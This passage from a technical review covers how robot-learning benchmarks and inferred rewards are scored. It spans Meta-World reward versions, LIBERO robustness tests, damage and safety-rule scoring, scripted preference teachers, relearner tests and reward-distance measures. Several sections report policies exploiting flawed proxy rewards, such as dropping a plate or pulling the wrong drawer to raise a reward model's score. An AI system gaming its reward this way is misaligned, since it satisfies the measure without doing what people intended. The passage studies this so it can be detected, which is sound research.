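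This is one observation on one task, and exploitation is not the only possible explanation. Episodes continue to earn reward after a success, so a policy that succeeds less often but faster can also have a higher return. Researchers would have to examine reward in failed episodes separately to distinguish these explanations.

### Two rewards under one name

V2 replaced V1 without clear documentation, and researchers kept comparing results from both. McLean and colleagues reran several algorithms on both versions, with ten seeds each. The table shows success rates on MT10, a set of ten tasks that one agent learns together. The published figures come from a single comparison in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

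| Algorithm | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |

In the published comparison, the apparent progress from one algorithm to the next came largely from a change of reward. Soft Modularization is last by a wide margin, but it was trained on the V1 reward and MOORE on V2. When all the algorithms train on V2, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead of MOORE, and on V1 it is ahead by ten points.

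McLean and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Meta-World's V1 and V2 rewards to scale. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward ranges from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, while the V2 reward stays between 0 and 10. An agent that learns many tasks has trouble predicting returns when the tasks' rewards differ greatly in scale. The algorithm PCGrad had a published success rate of 90% on MT10 but reached only 70.5% when rerun, probably because the original result used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists. Meta-World+ now lets researchers select either reward explicitly.

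### What this means for scripted teachers

A scripted teacher that compares clips by their summed dense reward would rank a clip of the robot holding the door nearly open above one of slower progress that ends in success. A learner that fits these rankings perfectly also reproduces this flaw in the reward. Its inference is excellent when measured by return, but the resulting policy may never open the door. A learner that misses the flaw may get a lower return but a higher success rate.

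The reward version also affects how reliable the teacher is. Suppose the total rewards of two clips differ by 10 under V2 and by 1,000 under V1, and the teacher's rationality constant is 0.1. The teacher then picks the better clip with probability 0.73 under V2 and almost always under V1. Two papers can therefore report the same rationality constant even though their teachers make mistakes at very different rates.

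Some dense rewards also give the teacher little basis for comparing clips. In 5,000 samples from Meta-World's Bin-Picking task, Cho and colleagues found that the reward arrives mainly when the robot completes the task. A teacher that uses this reward to compare two early clips scores them almost equally, even if one is clearly a better start. Cho and colleagues instead trained an agent until it succeeded every time and used its critic to estimate how far each clip fell short of the best possible behaviour. This makes the teacher's answers about early movements more informative, but the critic was trained on the handwritten reward.

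On Meta-World, a control run with the true reward should record the success rate as well as the return. In the V2 designers' tests, PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps, so up to five tasks may be hard to solve even with the true reward.

### What a high success rate shows

A success rate avoids the problem of partial credit, but it raises the question of whether the policy can do the task in general or only in the scenes used for training. Researchers have examined this most closely on LIBERO, which has four groups of ten tasks with instructions such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". For an instruction $l$, a success check $G$ and a time limit $H$, the score is

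$$J(\pi)=P\big[\,G(s_t,l)=1 \text{ for some } t\le H\,\big].$$

An episode counts as a success as soon as the check passes once. How the robot got there does not matter.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard test repeats the training tasks almost exactly. The instruction, room, objects and success check stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions shift slightly. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction's wording, the task or the surroundings. Three models with high standard scores, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, almost always failed when objects moved farther or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of episodes on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two never succeeded.

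The mistakes suggest that the models had partly memorised movements. When the salad dressing was missing, a model still reached to where it usually was and closed the gripper on air. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the model still picked up the salad dressing.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of four of the models, in percent.

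| Model | Original | New camera view | New robot pose | Reworded instruction | New lighting | New object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

The gap between UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT grows from two points on the original tasks to 55 points with a new camera view. One reason is that OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, which still shows the object up close when the outside camera moves.

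A failure with a new camera view is weak evidence of memorisation, because a policy trained with one fixed camera has had no chance to learn about other views. Language tests give stronger evidence because the scene stays familiar. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on the object-moving tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the models often went for the original object.

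Newer models have closed much of the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model that also predicts how the scene will change scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks. π0.5 was only 2.1 points behind on LIBERO-Plus. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Another recent variant, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares each policy's score in disturbed scenes with its score in undisturbed ones, which separates robustness from general skill.

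#### Shortcuts and partial credit

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) tests benchmarks for shortcuts, meaning policies that reach a high score without the ability the score is supposed to show. Its test policy is a small neural network on top of DINO, a pretrained image-recognition model. The policy came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four task groups. On CALVIN, another suite of instruction-following tasks, it matched widely used models but not the best ones. It scored well below the best models on RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 and SimplerEnv.

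A policy can score well on LIBERO by replaying demonstrated movements, so a high score is poor evidence of general manipulation skill. It is also poor evidence of reward inference, because the policy may not have inferred what the demonstrator wanted. The other suites resisted this shortcut, although they might have a different one.

Partial-credit scores need to be compared with the score for doing nothing. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five policies on 36 factory-style tasks, and none completed a task in 360 attempts. The policies scored 11.2% to 12.5% on a measure of how many target slots held a valid part, but an average of 12.3% of the slots already held one at the start. On a stricter measure that counted only newly moved parts, the best policy, π0.5, scored 0.4%.

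### Damage as a score

A policy that can do a task in any scene may still break something on the way, and most success checks don't measure this damage. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) presents a simulator add-on that tracks damage and 32 household tasks, 17 in OmniGibson (the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K) and 15 in RoboCasa. Most of the tasks offer a tempting shortcut, such as dropping a plate instead of setting it down.

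Every object and the robot start with a health of 100, and damage lowers it toward 0. The add-on tracks each rigid part separately, and an object's health equals that of its most damaged part. Mechanical damage depends on contact forces. At each physics step, the add-on splits every force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of these components over all contacts to get $F_\parallel$, which mostly reflects blows, and $F_\perp$, which mostly reflects squeezing. The damage in that step is

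$$d=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel+\beta F_\perp-E,\;0\big).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight impacts and squeezing, $E$ is the force the part can withstand, and $\Lambda$ is the health lost for each newton above $E$. OmniGibson, which also simulates temperature and liquids, uses similar formulas to reduce an object's health when heat, cold or water exceeds its limits.

#### Results with damage tracking

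Balaji and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, without training it further on their tasks. A safe completion here means the robot finished the task without causing any damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attach camera (OmniGibson) | 8% | 4% |
| Open microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up scrubber (OmniGibson) | 28% | 8% |
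| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% |
| Open single door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on microwave (RoboCasa) | 92% | 12% |
| Move object to microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on stove (RoboCasa) | 88% | 8% |

On the four RoboCasa tasks, GR00T completed 73% of episodes on average but only 18% safely. π0, another VLA model, completed 17.5%, none safely.

The damage signal also helped with training. Human operators steered the robot through five tasks, with live health bars shown in half of the demonstrations. A policy trained on all the counter-wiping demonstrations always completed the task, but it kept every object's health above 95, the experiment's threshold for safety, in only 35% of episodes. Policies completed tasks safely more often when they were trained only on demonstrations made with health bars, or on data with the damaging parts removed.

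For reinforcement learning, Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the task reward. Without this penalty, they rewarded a robot placing a plate only for the plate's distance from the goal and with a success bonus. The robot learned to drop the plate, because falling reduces the distance quickly. Almost none of its completions were safe, compared with more than 80% with the penalty. Training with damage signals also raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box.

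These experiments show that policies can learn to avoid what the add-on counts as damage. Because the same formula helps train the policies and then scores them, the experiments don't test whether it counts the right things.

#### The hand-set parameters

Users set the parameters for each object by hand. Balaji and colleagues publish all their values, so readers can calculate what the formula implies. The next table shows an initially undamaged object's health after a one-step blow along the direction of its acceleration.

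| Object | Load limit $E$ | Health lost per extra newton | Health after 40 N | Health after 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 N | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Beer bottle | 15 N | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine bottle | 50 N | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Plate | 50 N | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Coffee cup | 150 N | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Object with default values | 30 N | 0.1 | 99 | 97 |

For the wineglass and both bottles, health is practically a yes-or-no measure, because a force one newton above the limit destroys the object. The beer bottle breaks under a load of 16 N, about the weight of 1.6 kg, while the wine bottle withstands three times as much. A policy's safety score can therefore depend on which bottle is on the shelf, for reasons mostly unrelated to how real glass breaks.

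The formula also ignores how long a step lasts. If a gripper squeezes a default object with a constant 40 N, the object loses one point per physics step, so it is destroyed after 0.4 seconds with 4 ms steps but after 0.2 seconds with 2 ms steps. Adding up the sizes of all contact forces also counts false contacts and opposing forces that cancel out in the solver. The 270 N that the SimuGuard audit recorded at one false contact would, within one step, destroy every object listed in the table except the default object, which would lose 24 points.

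Balaji and colleagues reply that they aim for a reasonable proxy for unsafe contact rather than an exact model of materials, and that users can adjust the parameters. Such a proxy is enough to catch a robot that slams doors. But they report no experiment that varies the parameters, so nobody knows how much the safe completion rates, or policy rankings based on those rates, depend on them.

#### The test on a real robot

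The only outside check used a real Franka arm. Balaji and colleagues compared two policies on each of two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water. One policy had learned from demonstrations made without health bars, and the other from data without the damaging episodes. The researchers ran each policy ten times and judged by eye whether anything unsafe happened.

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
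|---|---|---|---|
| Made without health bars | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Damaging episodes removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

Unsafe trials fell from 15 in 20 to 3 in 20, a drop too large to be plausibly due to luck. This shows that filtering data by simulated damage can make a real robot's behaviour safer. Nobody compared simulated health with real damage object by object, so the trials don't establish that one predicts the other. The force limits remain largely untested, because the unsafe events included toppling a fragile object and spilling water on a laptop, which an observer can recognise without knowing how much force breaks a bottle.

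### Successes that break a safety rule

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to recordings of existing tasks instead of building new ones. It tests 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a larger version of RoboCasa. Its eight kinds of rule cover contact forces, disturbed objects, tilting, slipping, joint strain and collisions of the arm with itself. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 N, objects that are not part of the task may move at most 5 mm, and a held object may tilt at most 15°.

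These limits are based on safety standards, hardware limits and similar references, not on the behaviour of the tested policies. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so the tilt rule is off when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

The benchmark also measures how badly a policy breaks a rule. For most rules, severity rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit. If the limit is 200 N, for example, a force of 250 N has a severity of 0.25, and any force of 400 N or more has a severity of 1. An episode's score is the severity of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none.

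| Suite and policy | Success | Episodes without a violation | Successful but unsafe, of all episodes | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 0.147 |
| LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
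| RoboCasa-365, π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

Each of the 15 LIBERO policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. The share of episodes that are successful but unsafe is misleading by itself, because a policy that rarely succeeds has few of them. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest share on LIBERO, but its average severity is among the worst.

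Within the same group of tasks, more successful policies tended to be safer, but the relationship was weak. The Kendall rank correlation between success and safety was 0.34, where 1 means identical rankings. A success rate therefore cannot replace a measurement of safety.

#### How much depends on the limits

Fan and colleagues re-scored the same recordings with six moderately different sets of limits, a test that is missing for OopsieVerse. The policy rankings changed little, and their average correlation with the original rankings was 0.84. Halving the force limits had the largest effect, lowering the correlation for the safety rate to 0.55. The rankings are thus more reliable than the percentages, which depend directly on where the limits are set.

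Force is also the least reliable measurement. On LIBERO, a typical force violation lasted a single control step, which could be a real knock or a physics engine error. The false force reading of 412 N between a mug and a microwave in an earlier LIBERO example would exceed the 400 N mark for maximum severity. Disturbed objects and tilting are better evidence, because those violations typically lasted dozens of steps. Unsafe successes also occur outside simulation, making up 4 of 26 successes in a small test on a real arm that covered two of the eight kinds of rule.

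Some violations may come from the task rather than the policy. On 26 of the 58 tasks where at least three policies succeeded, every policy that succeeded did so unsafely at least once. On a RoboCasa task that involves taking an object out of a drawer, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. Either the task requires contact that the rules forbid or all the policies learned the same bad habit, but the recordings alone aren't enough to determine which.

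Safety labels can also distinguish between episodes that success checks score the same. Fan and colleagues paired 607 safe and unsafe successes of π0.5 that started from the same state, and trained the model to prefer the safe ones. A scripted teacher based only on success would have labeled every pair a tie. Over three training runs, the model's share of episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

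### The case for simple success checks

LIBERO-Safety, a separate benchmark from 2026, builds safety into the success check, so its success rate means something different from LIBERO's. Such differences can easily lead to false conclusions when results circulate under one name, as happened with Meta-World. Fan and colleagues therefore left the original checks unchanged and reported safety alongside them.

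A simple check also leaves the robot free to choose its method. It does not reward hovering near the goal, as a dense reward can, and it does not require an estimate of how much force a bottle can withstand. For reward inference, it provides a second measure, separate from the dense reward, that can reveal flaws in that reward.

Even simple checks can be wrong, because physics engine errors can turn a success into a failure or the reverse. Researchers have begun to audit these checks, as in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026). Mistakes in a check on an object's final position are fairly easy to find and correct. But if a benchmark combines that check with a dozen safety limits into one pass-or-fail result, a failed episode could mean that the robot missed the shelf, nudged a cup by 6 mm or triggered a false contact. If the benchmark records each measurement separately, a researcher who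 considers a 200 N force limit too lenient can apply a stricter one to the same episodes without running the policies again.

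## How is an inferred reward scored, and does good behaviour show that it is right?

Researchers usually score an inferred reward by training a policy on it and measuring that policy's return under the true reward. This shows how well the policy behaves in one environment, but a wrong reward can lead to good behaviour. Some researchers therefore train a second policy on the finished reward, or compare the inferred reward with the true one without training any policy.

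### The usual test

For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues chose two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot) and two Meta-World arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). The learner trains a policy on its current reward estimate, has a scripted teacher compare clips of the policy's behaviour, refits the estimate to those comparisons, and repeats. The policy is the sampler because it supplies the clips.

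On the walking tasks, the score is the sampler's true return divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, the score is the success rate, which keeps the flaws in Meta-World's dense rewards out of the final score, although the teacher's answers are still based on those rewards.

Most earlier experiments used a teacher that never errs. B-Pref adds five imperfect ones, each with a single defect.

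| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

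The Myopic teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a reward ten steps before the end of a clip counts 35% as much as one at the end.

Lee and colleagues ran two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, ten times with each teacher. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues rebuilt on PPO. PEBBLE first trains the policy to visit many different states, so that the early clips are varied, and recalculates the reward of all past experience whenever the reward estimate changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, but both algorithms often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle, so a learner does not always do best with an error-free teacher.

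### What scripted teachers leave out

The Mistake teacher gives the wrong answer at random in about one comparison in ten, whatever the clips show. People tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of clips, such as those that look alike or differ in one small but decisive detail. Random errors partly cancel out because most answers are still right for every kind of clip. If a teacher is usually wrong about one kind of clip, more comparisons only reinforce the error.

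Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built scripted teachers with errors of this second type. One teacher errs more often on similar clips, another on clips that differ in how much force the motors apply, and a third on pairs that the learned reward can barely separate. The researchers set error rates of 10% to 40% on three locomotion tasks and also tested on Meta-World.

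Li and colleagues mainly tested RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and discard random errors. Some of the patterned errors made it perform much worse, and algorithms without such a filter did better than RIME in most settings. On the two-legged walker, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to motor force than with random ones, especially at high error rates. An algorithm's ranking with the Mistake teacher is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank with people. They also used language models as teachers and found that their errors resembled the patterned kind.

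### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Gleave and colleagues give an example of a wrong reward that passes the usual test. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

A wrong reward can also fail in the original environment when a new policy is trained from scratch on the finished, frozen reward. Such a policy is called a relearner. Gleave and colleagues compared relearners trained on several rewards in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task in which a point robot must go around a wall to a goal. One reward came from scripted comparisons. Two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to separate the expert's behaviour from the sampler's while the sampler tries to maximise that reward. The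 table shows average true returns, where closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Sampler | Relearner | Relearner, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, based on states | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, based on states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL samplers did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but their relearners failed badly. The same training procedure worked with the true reward, so the procedure was not the problem. The relearners probably failed because the AIRL rewards were reasonable along the samplers' paths but wrong in places that a policy visits early in training.

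### A better sampler and a worse reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with rewards inferred from comparisons on HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of questions, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. A scripted teacher answered from the true reward according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the sampler and relearner both learned with SAC. For each total number of steps, they inferred the reward in ten separate runs and trained five relearners on each result, which gave 50 relearners.

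Larger budgets raised the sampler's true return but lowered the true return of the relearners. A researcher who chose the budget by the sampler's return alone would therefore have ended up with the least useful reward.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips are the cause. A sampler with a large budget soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two clips of good running. With a budget of 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good much more evenly. A reward fitted mostly to good running contains little information about the clumsy movements of an untrained policy, and every relearner starts as one. This remains a hypothesis, based on the spread of true rewards in example datasets from the smallest and largest budgets.

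Another test used a gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. A single neural network sometimes assigned very high rewards to outer-room states that were rare in its training data. Some relearners pursued these false rewards and ended with a true return near zero, while others did much better than their samplers.

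The researchers then trained five networks on different random selections of the data and averaged their outputs. The networks made different errors in the outer room, so averaging reduced the highest false rewards. With the averaged reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so the usual test would have shown no benefit from averaging.

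These results come from simple tasks, and the HalfCheetah reward is almost a linear function of what the learner observes. In the gridworlds, a larger sampler budget did not make relearning significantly worse, so the effect depends on the environment.

### Frozen reward models in 2026

Newer reward models are large networks that score a robot's result from a video and an instruction. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a frozen model of this kind. A robot arm in MuJoCo had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Pulling the upper drawer further open instead counted as a wrong-object failure. After initial supervised training, the policy had a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-object failure rate of 14.1%. The table shows the change after further training, in percentage points.

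| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes increased in each of the five training runs with Robometer, which would normally count as evidence for the reward, but wrong-object failures increased too. The run with the true measure shows that the robot could have learned the task without adding these failures.

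The explanation follows from how this kind of training works. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the initial one, $\pi_0$. With $r(\tau)$ for the score of an episode $\tau$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Suppose 17% of the initial episodes are successes, 14% are wrong-object failures and 69% are other failures, which achieved little. The reward model scores the first two kinds 0.8 and the last 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.6. Training then multiplies the weight of the first two by $e\approx 2.7$ relative to the last. Successes rise to 30% and wrong-object failures to 25%, because both replace some of the other failures. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they never score higher than successes.

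A standard accuracy check misses this. In the initial policy's episodes, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-object failures made up about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the 85% figure.

On a real robot arm, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training in simulation with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's own measure. Luo and colleagues removed most of the effect by re-rendering the video of each episode before scoring it. They put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, so that moving the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

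Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots all scored unsafe, clumsy or superficial behaviour higher than human evaluators would. They attribute this to training data that contain mostly successes, since researchers often discard failed attempts or keep them private. Adding even a modest amount of real bad behaviour to the data improved the models' agreement with people. Their explanation is similar to the one proposed for HalfCheetah, where a reward fitted mostly to good running gave poor guidance elsewhere.

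### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a new policy on the inferred reward takes a lot of computation, and if the policy fails, the cause may be a problem with the training. In a simulator, researchers can instead compare the inferred reward directly with the true one. They cannot just subtract one reward's values from the other's, because rewards with different values can favour the same policies.

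The main reason is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. These terms cancel along a path, except for the potential of the first state, which no policy can change.

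In the following example, an agent can stay in place or move between Start and Middle. From Middle it can also enter Goal, where it remains. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 in Middle and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 9 |
| Middle to Goal | 10 | 0 |
| Middle to Start | 0 | −10 |
| Stay in Middle | 0 | −1 |
| Stay in Start or Goal | 0 | 0 |

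The shaped reward for reaching the goal is 0, but the direct path from Start to Goal still has a return of $9+0.9\times0=9$, the same as its return of $0+0.9\times10=9$ under the original reward. An agent that goes to Middle, returns to Start and stays there gets 0 under the original reward and $9-0.9\times10=0$ under the shaped one. Every path from Start has the same return under both rewards, and every path from Middle has a return exactly 10 lower under the shaped reward. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order.

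#### EPIC

The first measure to allow for this was EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It first transforms both rewards to remove shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$ and adds the discounted average for leaving $s'$. The last term removes any constant. With all three states equally likely, the reward for moving from Start to Middle becomes

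$$0+0.9\times3.33-0-0.9\times1.11=2$$

for the original and

$$9+0.9\times(-3.67)-3-0.9\times0.78=2$$

for the shaped version. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In PointMaze, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.06 for the reward learned from comparisons and 0.40 and 0.89 for the two AIRL rewards, so a large distance identified the rewards that would fail in relearning. The distance depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a large false reward far from the goal. With transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance was only 0.02, although policies trained on it had a return of about −30. With a mixture of random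 and expert behaviour, which reached the false reward more often, the distance rose to 0.40.

EPIC also has a proven limit on regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}} .$$

$K$ is at least 1 and grows when the sample under-represents transitions that the optimal policies make. If every reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the distance, so the limit is informative only for distances below $1/(8K)$, which is at most 0.125. For most learned rewards, EPIC's record in experiments is a better reason to trust it than this limit.

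#### DARD

The average reward for leaving Start in the example includes a jump straight to Goal, which the agent cannot make. A learned reward's values for such impossible transitions are close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, which no training data would contain. The paper introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the transitions it evaluates are possible. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did.

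However, DARD needs a transition model and applies only to environments that behave like that model. EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions, since they may become possible in another environment. Researchers often have too few transitions for either method, a problem that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses.

#### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of measures that also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2. Every policy then has the same expected return under both, but EPIC treats them as different. One STARC measure replaces each reward with

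$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy, such as a random one. It then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

STARC has the strongest guarantee. Let $J$ be the expected true return and $d$ the distance. If the inferred reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

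$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J-\min_\pi J\big)\,d ,$$

with a constant $U$ that depends on the environment. A small distance therefore limits the damage from any switch that the inferred reward recommends, not just from a switch to its optimal policy. A matching lower limit means that a large distance always implies a bad case somewhere. Both proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

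Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. They also estimated STARC distances, which range from 0 to 2, from samples in Reacher, a MuJoCo task with a two-joint arm. The estimates ranked four altered rewards correctly, but the distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was estimated at 0.90 instead of 0 because sampling errors add up. Researchers can use such estimates to rank rewards, but the guarantee does not apply to the estimated distances.

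| Measure | Differences it ignores | What it needs besides both rewards | Guarantee after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and shaping | Varied states, actions and transitions | Limits the regret of the optimal policy, if the sample covers the transitions that matter |
| DARD | Scale and shaping | Transitions and a transition model | None proven |
| STARC | Scale, shaping and division among outcomes | Samples from the environment and the value of a fixed policy | Limits regret for any pair of policies in finite environments |

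A good result on one measure does not replace the others. In one gridworld from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards had the same optimal policy when every move worked, but different ones when the agent could slip. EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between the rewards without using any information about slipping. Researchers would need to recalculate STARC for the slippery version, since its guarantee covers only the environment in which they compute it.

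### Reward models tested on video

Robot reward models also need tests on real video, where no program computes the true reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos cover 52 tasks and five robots controlled by learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including general-purpose models.

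The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to be used for choosing which recordings to learn from. When several attempts at a task ended at different stages of completion, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder gave the highest final score to the most complete one in at least three quarters of tasks, compared with less than half for random choice.

They were much worse at noticing lost progress during an attempt, such as a dropped object. The next table shows how consistently scores rise over time in successful videos, how well final scores rank attempts, and how well the evaluator detects lost progress. For the first two measures, 1 is perfect.

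| Evaluator | Rise over time | Ranking of attempts | Losses detected | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |

The clock scores perfectly on the first measure, which is common in this literature, because time and progress rise together in a successful video. A high score therefore does not show that an evaluator understands the task. Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect, since moving an object to the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera showed too little to judge.

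*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. Human operators steered the robots through specific situations. In one set, the robot makes the same initial mistake each time, then ignores it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. An evaluator passes the test on a continuation only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. If a coin flip decided the direction at each stage, it would pass about 17% of the time. Another test plays a video of a successful attempt forward and then backward to check whether the score falls again.

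| Evaluator | Forward only | Forward, then backward | Continuations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 32.5% |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 26.5% |
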